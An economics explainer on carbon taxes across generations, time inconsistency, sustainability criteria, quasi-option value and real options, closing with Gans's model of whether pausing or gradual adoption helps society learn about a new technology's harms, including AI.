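In *Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win* (2021), Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues look for the carbon tax and transfers that give every present and future generation the same percentage gain in welfare, and make that gain as large as possible. They use this goal instead of maximising a discounted sum of welfare across generations. Their model has 55 overlapping generations, three fossil fuels that become more expensive to extract, and clean energy. With damage at the high end of estimates, the best tax starts at $70 and rises by 1.5% a year, and every generation's welfare rises by almost 5%.

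A carbon tax can benefit every generation if later generations compensate current ones, but the transfers can be large. Karp, Peri and Rezai (2021), in *Asset prices and incentives for climate policy*, summarise an example with a tax of $30 per ton of carbon dioxide, in which everyone gains 0.73%. Future generations pay 8% of their lifetime consumption, and current generations receive 1.2% of theirs. Subtracting the transfers suggests that the tax alone would cost current generations roughly half a percent and benefit later ones by nearly 9%.

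*Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?*, by Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues, models several world regions and finds that an equal gain for everyone requires exceptionally high payments from future generations in some regions. Capping the burden on any generation in any region at less than 10% of consumption still leaves everyone in the model at least 4% better off. But the paper also finds that carbon taxes do far too little unless all the major emitters, especially China, adopt them immediately.

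What counts as a gain depends on the starting point. Kotlikoff and colleagues measure gains against a future in which the living keep polluting freely, so the potential victims are in effect paying the polluters to stop. Someone who thinks later generations have a right to an undamaged climate would start from a future without the damage, and would not count the 8% payment as part of a gain for them. Debt is also harder to justify when the technology is only possibly harmful, because if it would have been harmless, later taxpayers will repay the debt and get nothing in return.

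### Asset prices as a motive for the living

People alive today may also benefit from protecting the future because they own things that will last. A farm is worth more today if buyers expect its soil to be fertile in fifty years, even if the current owner will be dead by then.

*The Political Economy of Environmental Policy with Overlapping Generations* (Karp and Rezai, 2012) models an economy in which the old own the capital and sell it to the young, while everyone overuses a natural resource that nobody owns. A tax on using the resource lowers today's real wages and profits but raises future profits by protecting the resource. The price of capital reflects those future profits, so the old gain as soon as the government introduces the tax. The young lose, because their wages depend only on current productivity and they pay full value for the capital they buy. If the old let the young have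 a larger share of the tax revenue, both generations gain.

In a numerical version, selfish generations agree on a new tax in every period. The combined lifetime welfare of the first two generations rises by 3% to 7%, and later generations gain about 3%. The resource settles at 38% of its natural maximum, compared with 28% without the tax.

These figures assume, unusually, that people do not mind how unevenly they spread their consumption between youth and old age. Karp, Peri and Rezai (2024) dropped this assumption in their later paper, *Selfish Incentives for Climate Policy*. They find that with a curvature of γ = 2, the value Nordhaus used, climate policy *lowers* the price of capital. They conclude that changes in asset prices have only a small effect on the path of carbon, and that young people's concern for their own consumption in old age matters much more. But that concern gives today's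 voters little reason to prevent damage that begins in 60 years, when most of them will be dead.

Asset prices also give some owners a reason to resist climate policy, which reduces the value of fossil fuel companies. Karp and colleagues note that these companies were worth about $5 trillion in the mid-2010s. That was a small part of the more than $284 trillion in financial assets worldwide, but the companies' owners had much more at stake per dollar invested than holders of broad portfolios.

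### Why later governments may undo the plan

A fund, a debt or a ban lasts only as long as later governments keep it. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* defines a time-consistent policy as one that a future policymaker has no opportunity or no incentive to abandon. In 1968, the economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak described how an incentive to abandon a plan can arise even without new information. In their model, each generation gives full weight to its own consumption and applies an extra discount to the consumption of all later generations.

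Suppose the extra discount halves the weight each generation gives to every later one, and today's generation considers a plan in which the next generation gives up 1 unit to save the generation after it 1.5 units. Today's generation counts the loss as 0.5 and the benefit as 0.75, so it approves the plan. When the next generation takes over, it counts its own loss in full, as 1, but still counts the benefit as 0.75, so it cancels the plan.

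Official discount rates that fall with the horizon can have the same effect. Under the schedule Freeman and Groom recommended for Britain, spending £1 in year 40 to avoid a £1.30 loss in year 50 looks worthwhile today, because the rate between those years is 2.5% and the avoided loss is worth £1.01 in year 40. But in year 40, officials using the same schedule will apply the 3% near-term rate, value the avoided loss at £0.96 and reject the project.

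Today's generation can respond by changing its successors' incentives. If it improves the safer technology enough to cut the next generation's cost from 1 to 0.7, the next generation compares that cost with a benefit it values at 0.75 and carries out the plan. If the next generation were certain to carry out the plan anyway, the cost saving would be worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to today's generation. Because the plan would otherwise fail, the investment is worth 0.5 × (1.5 − 0.7) = 0.4, and most of that value comes from changing the next generation's decision.

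Harstad (2020), in *Technology and Time Inconsistency*, works out which technologies governments should subsidize because of time inconsistency. The best subsidies are larger for technologies that make future green investment more worthwhile, take longer to mature, or come early in the supply chain. Politicians who fear losing power have the same motive to subsidize these technologies. Harstad estimates that time inconsistency can justify subsidies about as large as those that externalities justify, and that the two together justify more than the sum of what each justifies alone. An earlier version, Harstad (2015), also recommends taxing polluting technology and climate adaptation technology, the latter because adaptation makes damage easier to live with and so gives a later government less reason to prevent it.

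A government that favours the damaging technology can use the same method to tie its successors to it. A later government that changes course because of new evidence is not being inconsistent. To test a plan for time inconsistency, a modeller can solve the model again from a later date with beliefs unchanged. If the best plan from that date differs from the rest of the original plan, the original was time-inconsistent, and the modeller should not assume that anyone will follow it.

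### What sustainability criteria permit

*Discounted utilitarianism* adds up the welfare of all generations, with later welfare discounted at ρ, the rate of pure time preference in the Ramsey rule. *Sustainability criteria* limit how badly a plan may treat later generations, whatever the total welfare. To compare them, suppose every generation has welfare 10 with the safer technology, generations are 30 years apart, and the new technology is certain to be harmful. "Yes" means the criterion ranks adoption at least as high as staying with the safer technology.

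| Plan | Welfare today, in 30 years, in 60 years, later | Discounting at 4% | Solow | Chichilnisky | Asheim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt, with a fund | 10.73, 10, 10, 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adopt, no fund, one generation harmed | 11, 10, 7, 10 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Adopt, no fund, all generations harmed from year 60 | 11, 10, 7, 7 | Yes | No | Depends on the weights | No |

The bottom row shows the main objection to discounted utilitarianism. At 4%, a loss of 3 units by every generation from year 60 onwards has a present value of 0.39, so the criterion accepts making all those people 30% worse off in exchange for a one-off gain of 1. It rejects the trade if ρ is below about 2.8% for the permanent loss, or 1.8% for the single one, but nothing in the criterion itself protects later generations.

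In 1974, Robert Solow examined a rule that judges a plan by how well off its worst-off generation is. The rule rejects both plans without a fund because each leaves someone with 7. The objection is that the rule can keep a poor society poor. If the first generation is the worst off, the rule forbids it to save anything for its descendants, however much they would gain.

In the 1990s, Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a criterion that takes a weighted average of the discounted sum and the level of welfare in the very long run. A permanent loss lowers the long-run part by 3, so the criterion rejects the plan in the bottom row unless the discounted part has more than 83% of the weight. Its weakness is that a loss that eventually ends, even after a thousand years, leaves the long-run part unchanged, so the generation that falls to 7 in the middle row gets no protection beyond ordinary discounting.

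Geir Asheim and Tapan Mitra proposed discounting the welfare of later generations only when they are better off than the present one. When they would be worse off, their welfare takes priority. A poor generation may then save for richer descendants, which answers the objection to Solow's rule. But if later people will be even slightly poorer than the living, no gain to the living can make up for a further small loss to them.

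Returning the probability of harm to 0.2 raises the expected welfare of the generation in year 60 from 7 to 9.4. That is below 10, so adoption without a fund still fails Solow's and Asheim's rules. Chichilnisky's rule becomes easier to meet, and adoption passes even with a permanent loss once the discounted part has more than 39% of the weight. These results assume that the planner applies the criteria to expected welfare. Applying Solow's rule to each possible outcome separately would mean rejecting the technology at any probability of harm above zero, and would rule out almost every new technology.

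## Pricing a choice that cannot be undone

The calculations so far have compared plans that the planner fixes at the start. A planner who can postpone adoption may find out whether the technology is harmful before committing to it. If adopters cannot later give the technology up, the chance to find out first has a value that an ordinary net present value calculation omits.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that could not be restored once developed, where information about what development would destroy arrives over time. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, looked at a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. In both cases, a planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their expected values makes irreversible commitments too readily, even if the planner is not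 averse to risk.

### Waiting in the running example

Suppose that adoption in the running example is irreversible, and that next period the planner will learn for certain whether the technology is harmful, even if nobody has adopted it. (Some harms come to light only through use, which changes the problem and needs separate treatment.)

Adopting now is worth 0.38, as before, because a planner who cannot exit gains nothing from learning later whether the technology is harmless. A planner who waits gives up the first period's gain and adopts in the second period only if the technology is harmless, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72. The planner should wait, even though adoption has a positive expected value in each period.

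A planner who waited and learned nothing would still adopt next period, for an expected 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so that much of the 0.72 does not depend on learning. The other 0.54 comes from being able to act on the information, and economists call it the *quasi-option value*. It is the value of not adopting now if the planner will learn the truth, minus the value of not adopting now if the planner will not. Michael Hanemann analysed it in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989). Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, show that it can never be negative, because the planner can always ignore the information.

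| | The planner learns the truth next period | The planner learns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, no exit | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Adopt now, free exit | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Wait | 0.72 | 0.18 |

Waiting is best only when the planner will learn more and cannot exit after adopting. With free exit, adopting now is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92, because the planner collects the first period's gain and quits if the news is bad. Losing the exit lowers this value to 0.38, and the difference of 0.54 equals the quasi-option value. Both are the value of being able to avoid a loss of 3 next period, which has a probability of 0.2 (0.9 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.54).

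The quasi-option value is larger than the most the planner should pay for the information. The planner's best choice is to adopt now if no learning is possible, which is worth 0.38, and to wait if it is, which is worth 0.72. The prospect of learning is therefore worth 0.34 today. Fisher and Hanemann prove that the quasi-option value is always at least as large as this value of information, because it is measured against waiting without learning, which may not be an uninformed planner's best choice.

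Irreversibility raises the standard for adoption without ruling it out. It lowers the break-even belief μ from 0.25 to about 0.15. If μ were 0.1 instead of 0.2, adopting now would be worth 1.14 and waiting 0.81, so the planner should adopt now.

### How good the information has to be

Real tests miss things. Let s be the detection rate, the probability that a test reveals the harm if the technology is harmful, and assume there are no false alarms. If the test finds nothing, the planner adopts, sometimes wrongly. Waiting is then worth

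β[(b − μd) + sμ(d − b)] = 0.18 + 0.54s.

This exceeds 0.38 only if s, the share of harmful technologies that the test catches, is above 0.2/0.54, or about 37%. Below that share, waiting avoids less expected loss than the 0.2 in expected gain it gives up by delaying adoption one period.

Suppose instead that adopters may be unable to quit, with probability η, and that the same evidence arrives whether or not anyone adopts. Waiting is then better only if s × η exceeds 0.37, where s is the share of harmful technologies that the test catches. If the test catches 60% of them, delay is worthwhile when η is 0.7, since the product is 0.42, but not when η is 0.5. An argument for delay therefore has to show both that the technology would be hard to remove and that people would learn enough by waiting, but those who argue for delay often establish one and say little about the other.

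Technologies with the same expected damage can also differ in how much they justify waiting:

| Probability of harm, μ | Damage, d | Expected value per period | Quasi-option value | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 32% |

The simple expected-value rule treats all three rows alike. The case for waiting is strongest in the bottom row, where harm is least likely but worst, because waiting there prevents the most damage relative to the benefit given up. That harm may also be the hardest to test for.

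Fisher and Hanemann give an example with partly real numbers. A search in the Sierra de Manantlán, in the Mexican state of Jalisco, found a wild perennial relative of corn, which breeders hoped to turn into a crop that would not need replanting each year. Developing the land could have destroyed the plant first. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving the land would bring any such benefit, and put the expected future benefits at $0.76 billion for preservation and $3.11 billion for development. An analyst who used only those averages would develop the land now for any gain in the current period. If the analyst also allows for learning about the benefits later, the current gain must exceed $328 million to justify developing now. The probabilities are assumptions, so the $328 million figure illustrates the method and is not a valuation of the plant.

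### When the value never stops moving

In the two-period example, the planner gets an answer on a known date. More often, the estimate of a project's benefits keeps changing and no final answer comes. Economists handle this with methods for pricing financial options, an approach known as *real options*. The standard account is a 1994 textbook by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck.

Let V be the present value of the benefits of an irreversible step, as estimated today, and let K be its one-off cost. V grows at an average rate α and fluctuates with volatility σ, the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. The planner can take the step at any time, and the best rule is to act once V reaches a threshold V*.

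One unit of money paid on the day V first reaches V* has an expected present value of (V/V*)^n, where n is the number above 1 that solves

½σ²n(n − 1) + αn = r.

The left-hand side is the expected growth rate of V^n, which has to match the discount rate r. Waiting for V* is therefore worth (V* − K) × (V/V*)^n. A higher threshold brings a larger net gain, but the planner has to wait longer for it and may never get it. The threshold that balances the two is

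V* = K × n/(n − 1).

With r = 4%, no drift and 20% volatility, the equation for n reduces to n(n − 1) = 2, so n = 2 and V* = 2K. The planner should therefore wait until the benefits are twice the costs. For example, if K = 1 and V = 1.5, acting now yields 0.5, while waiting for V to reach 2 is worth (2 − 1) × (1.5/2)² = 0.56.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, applies this rule to a pollutant. A country emits 300,000 tons a year and can stop permanently for $2 billion. The pollutant decays by 2% a year, and each ton in the environment currently does $20 of damage a year. Stopping would bring benefits of $2.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports it, as it would at any annual damage above $16 a ton. With 20% volatility in that damage, however, the planner should wait until it reaches $32.

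| Volatility of damage | Benefits needed, as a multiple of costs | Damage per ton that triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | $16 |
| 10% | 1.4 | $23 |
| 20% | 2 | $32 |
| 40% | 3.7 | $60 |

A later note, *A remark on R.S. Pindyck*, corrects Pindyck's solution for damage that rises with the square of the pollution stock. It confirms his solution for the simpler case used for these figures, in which damage rises in proportion to the stock.

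A country that waits for the trigger may never act. With no drift, the chance that damage ever climbs from $20 to the $32 trigger is 20/32, or 62.5%. In the other 37.5% of cases the country keeps polluting forever, which is the right decision under the model because damage stays below $32.

A higher discount rate lowers the multiple, but it raises the trigger because damage avoided far in the future counts for less. At r = 2%, the multiple is 2.6 and the trigger is $14, while at 8% they are 1.6 and $87. A hurdle of "twice the costs" taken from one study is therefore wrong for a planner who uses a different discount rate.

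Volatility, σ, is harder to choose because nobody can look it up for a new technology. It measures how much the estimate of V will move from year to year, not how unsure the planner is today. If experts disagree widely about a harm and will disagree just as widely in twenty years, the uncertainty is large but the estimate hardly moves, so the planner gains little by waiting. A modeller who sets σ high because "the science is uncertain" is therefore assuming that the science will soon improve.

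Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous add learning to the continuous version in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*. Their planner does not know whether the cost of pollution is trending up or down, and infers the trend by observing costs over time. The planner should pay for the emissions cut once the belief in a rising trend passes a threshold, and this threshold increases over time. This is partly because the same belief reached later goes with a lower current cost of pollution, so the planner gains less by acting. Higher volatility delays action on average, as in Pindyck's model, but the planner acts sooner if the two possible trends are further apart.

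### When protection is the irreversible step

In Pindyck's example, the irreversible step is spending money to end the pollution, so the option value is a reason to delay protection. In the running example, the irreversible step is adopting the damaging technology, so the option value is a reason to delay adoption. Many real decisions involve both kinds of irreversibility. For example, a power company that installs filters cannot get its money back, and a lake that turns acidic may not recover.

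Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, compares spending $2 billion now with waiting ten years to decide. By then, the planner will know whether the damage per ton is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. A planner who waits would spend the money only if the damage is $30 per ton.

Acting now has an opportunity cost of $1.330 billion, because a planner who waits would pay later and has a 50% chance of never paying at all. But acting now also avoids $1.243 billion of damage that waiting would allow, $0.824 billion from ten more years of emissions and $0.419 billion from emissions that continue afterwards if the damage turns out to be low. Waiting is therefore worth $87 million more than acting now, even though acting now passes the ordinary cost-benefit test by $500 million.

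The margin is small, and modest changes reverse the decision:

| Change to the example | Better choice | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wait | $87 million |
| The pollutant decays by 1% a year instead of 2% | Act now | $162 million |
| Damage turns out to be $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30 | Wait | $506 million |
| The planner can recover 90% of the cost after ten years | Act now | $98 million |

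Pindyck treats the slower-decay case as evidence that more irreversible damage favours early action. But slower decay also increases the total damage from each ton, which raises the benefit of stopping from $2.5 billion to $3 billion. With the benefit held at $2.5 billion, the decay rate does not affect the decision. The example shows that larger damage favours acting early, but not whether irreversibility does so by itself. Being unable to remove pollution constrains the planner only if the planner might later want negative net emissions. A condition of this kind is central to Alistair Ulph and David Ulph's 1997 model of global warming.

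The widest margin in the table comes from spreading the two outcomes further apart, which favours waiting even though the worst case is now worse. If damage turns out to be high, the planner pays for protection whether now or later, so the severity of the worst case does not affect the choice once the average is fixed. Only the mild outcome matters, because only then would the planner regret having spent the money. Pindyck calls this the "good news principle". In the running example, by contrast, the planner would regret adoption only if the technology proved harmful, so only the bad outcome enters the quasi-option value. A modeller can tell which way more uncertainty will push a decision by identifying the outcome in which someone would want to undo the irreversible step.

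The case for delay is weaker when planners can recover part of the cost. In Pindyck's example, recovery matters only if the planner would get back more than 62.5% of the cost. Below that, it is better to keep the policy even when damage is low. In *Invest or Exit?*, Kwon (2009) finds a similar effect for a declining firm that can invest once and close at any time. If the investment raises profits enough, greater volatility makes the firm invest sooner, because being able to close limits its losses but not its gains.

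Protection can also be partial. Pindyck considers a case in which each further ton of emissions costs more to eliminate. If the first ton costs $4,000, waiting is better by $68 million. If it costs $1,000, acting at once is better by $76 million, and the planner starts by cutting emissions from 300,000 tons to about 117,000. When some cuts are cheap, the option value of delay applies mainly to the expensive ones.

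Charles Kolstad's models from the 1990s, which Pindyck summarises, give a more general result. If pollution is permanent and protection involves no sunk cost, then the faster the planner expects to learn, the less society should pollute now. If even part of the cost of protection is sunk, faster expected learning can justify either more or less pollution now. Settling the question for a particular technology therefore requires numbers for both the permanence of the pollution and the sunk cost of protection.

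### Whether expecting to learn favours caution

All these examples add up benefits and damages in money. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) restates Larry Epstein's more general 1980 theorem on how expecting better information affects a planner's decision today. The result depends on how much a little more adoption today would raise or lower the value of next period's best decision, an effect that varies with what the planner will believe by then. If the effect is concave in that later belief, so that spreading beliefs out lowers its average, better information calls for less adoption today, and if it is convex, for more.

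The running example meets the condition for caution. If the planner's later probability of harm is below 0.25, extra adoption today changes nothing next period, because the planner would adopt fully anyway. Above 0.25, it locks in an expected loss, which reaches 3 when harm is certain. A planner who learns nothing keeps a probability of 0.2, so the effect of extra adoption is zero. For a planner who learns the truth, the average effect is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6. Discounted by one period, this is −0.54, the negative of the quasi-option value.

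Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich applied the theorem in 2000 to a planner who cares about welfare rather than money. They assumed constant relative risk aversion, the c^(−γ) formula behind the Ramsey rule, and found that the prospect of better information favours caution only if the curvature γ is below 1.

Information has two effects on how much a planner leaves for later. Suppose better knowledge will let people use whatever is left more effectively, as if each unit became h units. This multiplies the usefulness of leaving another unit by h. But later people will also be better off, which multiplies the value to them of each unit they consume by h^(−γ). The combined effect is to multiply the value of leaving another unit by h^(1−γ). If γ is below 1, the planner leaves more. If γ is above 1, the planner leaves less, because better-informed people will need less help.

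In an example with h = 1.2, a planner with no pure time preference would split consumption equally between now and later if no information were coming.

| γ | Change in the value of leaving one more unit | Share left for later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +10% | 54.5% |
| 1 | none | 50% |
| 2 | −17% | 47.7% |

For small risks, Gollier, Jullien and Treich also stated the condition as a comparison of two properties of preferences. Absolute risk aversion, γ/c here, measures how strongly people dislike a gamble. Absolute prudence, (γ + 1)/c, measures how strongly uncertainty makes them save. Expected learning favours caution if prudence is more than twice risk aversion, or γ + 1 > 2γ, which again means γ is below 1.

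The values of γ in the debate over discount rates are all at least 1, and Stern's is exactly 1, the neutral case. The running example has a clear result partly because its planner is indifferent to risk, which amounts to setting γ to 0.

Narain and colleagues think economists have read too much into such conditions. Epstein's theorem guarantees that caution is right when its condition holds, but caution may still be right when the condition fails. They also dispute that risk aversion makes the argument for caution fail. In the usual formula, γ measures both aversion to risk and reluctance to let consumption vary over time. When they separated the two in simulations of a savings problem, learning reduced saving only when people were reluctant to shift consumption between periods, and it could do so whether risk aversion was low or high. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that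 the argument for caution fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption, but holds more widely than economists had recognised.

Narain and colleagues call the failures special cases that probably matter little in practice. This is persuasive for a dam or a road, where analysts add up benefits in money, but less so for a technology that could change a whole society's income. That is because the planner must then convert consumption into welfare, and most economists do so with a γ of 1 or more.

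### What is left of the precautionary principle

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The models support this much, since the planner in the running example holds back at a belief of only 0.2, which is far from proof.

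Advocates sometimes argue that society should be stricter now because science will improve. This holds when the damaging step is the hard one to undo, the information will be good enough, and the planner's preferences meet conditions like those above. It can fail when protection is expensive and its cost cannot be recovered, or when γ exceeds 1. The argument against regulating until the science improves is also incomplete, because it depends on the same facts with the roles reversed.

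The condition on γ compares a planner who expects to learn more with one who expects to learn less, when both face the same danger. It does not imply that risk-averse people should be less careful. A planner with γ = 2 minds large losses more than one with γ = 0.5, and may well refuse a technology that the other would accept. But expecting better information gives the planner with γ = 2 no additional reason to refuse.

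### Common errors

One mistake is to count the option value twice. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann explain that this value acts as a tax on development, correcting an analysis that has ignored learning. A planner who ignored learning and valued waiting at only 0.18 can subtract the option value of 0.54 from the 0.38 for adoption and correctly decide to wait. If the planner has instead valued waiting at 0.72, that figure already includes the 0.54. Adding it again gives 1.26, which is too high because even a perfect answer next period is worth only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

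Another mistake is to confuse the quasi-option value with the net benefit of waiting. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their paper to correct the economist A. M. Freeman, who had concluded that the quasi-option value could be negative. A positive quasi-option value does not by itself justify delay. At μ = 0.1 the quasi-option value is 0.27, but waiting also gives up an expected gain of 0.6 this period, so the net benefit of waiting is −0.33.

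Analysts who put averages into a spreadsheet assume, usually without saying so, that no information will arrive. This assumption shows in models where the planner never acts differently after learning something. People arguing for a pause just as often assume the opposite, that waiting will bring an answer. The OECD points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Information rarely comes from the passage of time alone, so anyone proposing to wait should name the research to be done, who will pay for it and which result would end the wait. In the running example, a research programme that costs more than 0.34 in today's value is not worth having even if certain to succeed.

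Regulators can also apply a real-options hurdle to only one side. For example, they might require a restriction's benefits to be twice its costs because compliance spending is sunk, but allow an irreversible technology as soon as its expected benefits exceed its expected damage. This favours the technology before they have looked at any evidence about it.

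## Deciding how the harm will be discovered

In the running example, waiting is worthwhile only if the planner finds out next period whether the technology is harmful, even though nobody has used it. Many proposals for delay rest on the same assumption. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols. Acemoglu and Lensman, whose model favours gradual adoption, also assume that society learns about the risks as time passes.

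Gans objects that some harms can be discovered only through real use. In such cases, a pause delays the benefits without revealing the harms. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the argument for general readers, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before a technology is on the market.

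Evidence of harm can come from the passage of time, from tests before release, or from use. Gans groups time and tests as "lab learning" because in both cases the chance of finding the harm does not depend on how many people have adopted the technology.

### Gans's model

The planner chooses the share x of the economy that adopts the technology in the first period, and another share for the second. If the technology is harmful, evidence of the harm appears by the end of the first period with probability x. Full adoption is therefore certain to reveal the harm, adoption by half the economy reveals it half the time, and the harm can't be discovered if nobody adopts. A harmless technology never produces evidence of harm. The damage from a harmful one occurs whether or not anyone notices it.

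If no evidence appears, Bayes' rule lowers the planner's belief from μ to

μ′ = μ(1 − x)/(1 − μx).

The planner then adopts fully in the second period if μ′ is below the break-even belief b/d, which is 0.25 in the running example. Multiplying the value of doing so by the probability of a quiet first period gives

(1 − μx)(b − μ′d) = (b − μd) + μx(d − b).

The first term on the right is the planner's expected payoff from adopting in the second period without learning anything. The second is the expected loss avoided by learning. With probability μx, the technology is harmful and the planner finds out, which avoids a net loss of d − b.

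### When adopters can quit

If adoption is reversible, a planner who is willing to continue after a quiet period expects a total of

x(b − μd) + β[(b − μd) + μx(d − b)].

With μ = 0.2, this comes to 0.18 + 0.74x. Each unit of first-period adoption adds 0.2 directly and 0.54 through what it reveals. Full adoption is worth 0.92, but this planner would adopt fully even with no prospect of learning.

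The prospect of learning matters more to a pessimist, a planner who puts the probability of harm, μ, above 0.25. At μ = 0.3, full adoption loses an expected 0.2 in the first period, but it also reveals whether to continue. If the technology is harmless, continuing is worth 1 in the second period.

| First-period share | First-period value | Belief after a quiet period | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
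| 0% | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.02 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| 50% | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 100% | −0.20 | 0 | 0.43 |

A 10% trial is worse than nothing, because a quiet period leaves the belief above 0.25 and the planner gives up on the technology anyway. The best choice is always full adoption or none. Full adoption is worth b − μd + β(1 − μ)b, which is positive as long as

μ < (1 + β)b/(d + βb) = 1.9/4.9 ≈ 0.39.

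Gans's January 2024 draft mistakenly has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 0.61. A belief of 0.5 falls below that limit, yet adoption is then worth 1 − 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.55. Any cutoff taken from the draft, or from the version that *Economic Policy* published in 2025, is worth checking against the planner's objective in the same way.

### When adopters cannot quit

If adoption is irreversible, whoever adopted in the first period has to live with the harm in the second. Learning can protect only the share of the economy that has not yet adopted, so the expected total becomes

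(x + β)(b − μd) + βμ(d − b) × x(1 − x).

The product x(1 − x) makes partial adoption attractive. With no adoption there is no evidence, and with full adoption there is nobody left to act on it. The total is highest when

x = ½ + (b − μd)/[2βμ(d − b)].

With μ = 0.2, the best share to adopt is 0.5 + 0.2/1.08, or about 0.69. It is worth 0.43, compared with 0.38 for full adoption and 0.18 for waiting and then adopting without better information. The formula in the draft gives a share of 0.94, which is worth only 0.40.

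An optimist, who puts the probability that the technology is harmful below 0.25, should let more than half the economy adopt it, and a pessimist should let less than half. If the optimist's probability is below about 0.15, the whole economy should adopt. The cutoff is the same in the perfect-information version of the waiting problem, because when nearly everyone adopts, anyone still holding back is nearly certain to learn the truth.

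A pessimistic planner also has to compare the best partial share with never adopting, which is worth zero. At a belief of μ = 0.28, the best share is 42% and is worth 0.03. At μ = 0.3, it is 38% and is worth −0.07, so the planner should not adopt at all. The best share drops from 41% to zero at about μ = 0.286. The draft's limit is 0.33 because it is based only on whether a quiet period would persuade the planner to expand, and omits the comparison with never adopting.

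Gans suggests that with more than two periods, a pessimist might begin with a small share and expand as more periods pass without visible harm. Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025), in *Gradual learning from incremental actions*, study a related problem in continuous time. In their model, adopters cannot quit, and each keeps producing evidence for everyone else. The prospect of learning tends to raise the best level of adoption when people doubt the technology and lower it when they are confident. This agrees with Gans's result and does not depend on there being only two periods.

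### When the laboratory finds the harm

Suppose tests reveal the harm with probability s, regardless of how many people adopt. If adopters can quit, today's adoption doesn't affect what the planner will learn or can do about the harm. An optimist therefore adopts at once and a pessimist waits for the results. Each would make the same first-period choice if there were no tests.

If adopters cannot quit, they face the earlier choice between adopting now and waiting. Waiting is then better if tests catch more than 37% of harmful technologies.

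Gans summarises the effect of learning on first-period adoption in a table.

| | Adopters can quit | Adopters cannot quit |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by use | Accelerate | Delay if optimistic, accelerate if pessimistic |
| Laboratory learning | Same | Delay if optimistic, same if pessimistic |

"Accelerate" here means that learning raises the value of an extra unit of adoption, even if the decision doesn't change. The next table gives the best first-period share in the running example for several beliefs, assuming a perfect laboratory test.

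| Belief, μ | No learning | By use, can quit | By use, cannot quit | Test, can quit | Test, cannot quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.27 | 0% | 100% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a belief of 0.27, learning by use changes the best choice from refusal to full adoption if people can quit, and to a large trial if they cannot. At 0.2, a perfect test changes the best choice from full adoption to waiting, but only if people cannot quit. The source of information makes no difference to someone nearly sure either way. According to Economic Policy's summary, if nothing can be learned during a pause, there is no option but to push forward unless "you are really worried". In the running example, "really worried" means a belief above 0.39 if adopters can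 quit and above 0.286 if they cannot.

Both kinds of evidence may be available. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, use *testing value* to mean the extra value of evidence that comes from development itself, beyond what would have come to light anyway. They find that testing value often leads to partial development, whereas waiting for outside information leads to full development or none. The running example behaves the same way if adoption is irreversible and tests and use each have an independent chance of catching the harm. Better laboratory tests reduce the amount of real use that a planner needs for learning, so the best first-period share falls from 69% with no tests to 55% if tests catch 30% of harmful technologies, 37% if they catch half, and zero once they catch about 69%.

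### What tests can and cannot reveal

Laboratory tests work when the process being tested behaves the same way outside the laboratory. Gans cites drugs, medical treatments, building codes and the safety of physical products as examples of successful screening before release. Tests are less reliable when the outcome depends on how people respond, because people respond in different ways and then react to one another. A test can measure a product's direct effect on its user much more easily than the effects that arise once many people have changed their behaviour, which economists call equilibrium effects.

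A new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short trial but still change how people behave once everyone uses it. A short trial can also make a technology look worse than it is. Generative AI makes it harder for schools to assess students and may discourage students from working. A short classroom trial would pick up these harms but might miss the new, personalised ways of learning that develop over several years, and so hold back a technology that is beneficial on balance.

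Toxicity tests on CFCs would have missed the danger to the ozone layer. Rowland and Molina identified that danger eleven years before anyone described the ozone hole, but only because they asked what happened to the gases in the upper atmosphere. A model's detection rate s therefore has to refer to a particular test for a particular harm.

### How mitigation changes the value of learning

Society can also lower d by preparing to limit the damage if the technology turns out to be harmful. Gans suggests better social security and education for displaced workers, tools against misinformation, and stronger cybersecurity. Some measures have to come early. For example, an archive of documents and images with tamper-proof time stamps would help people expose later forgeries of the historical record, but only if someone builds it before the forgeries are common.

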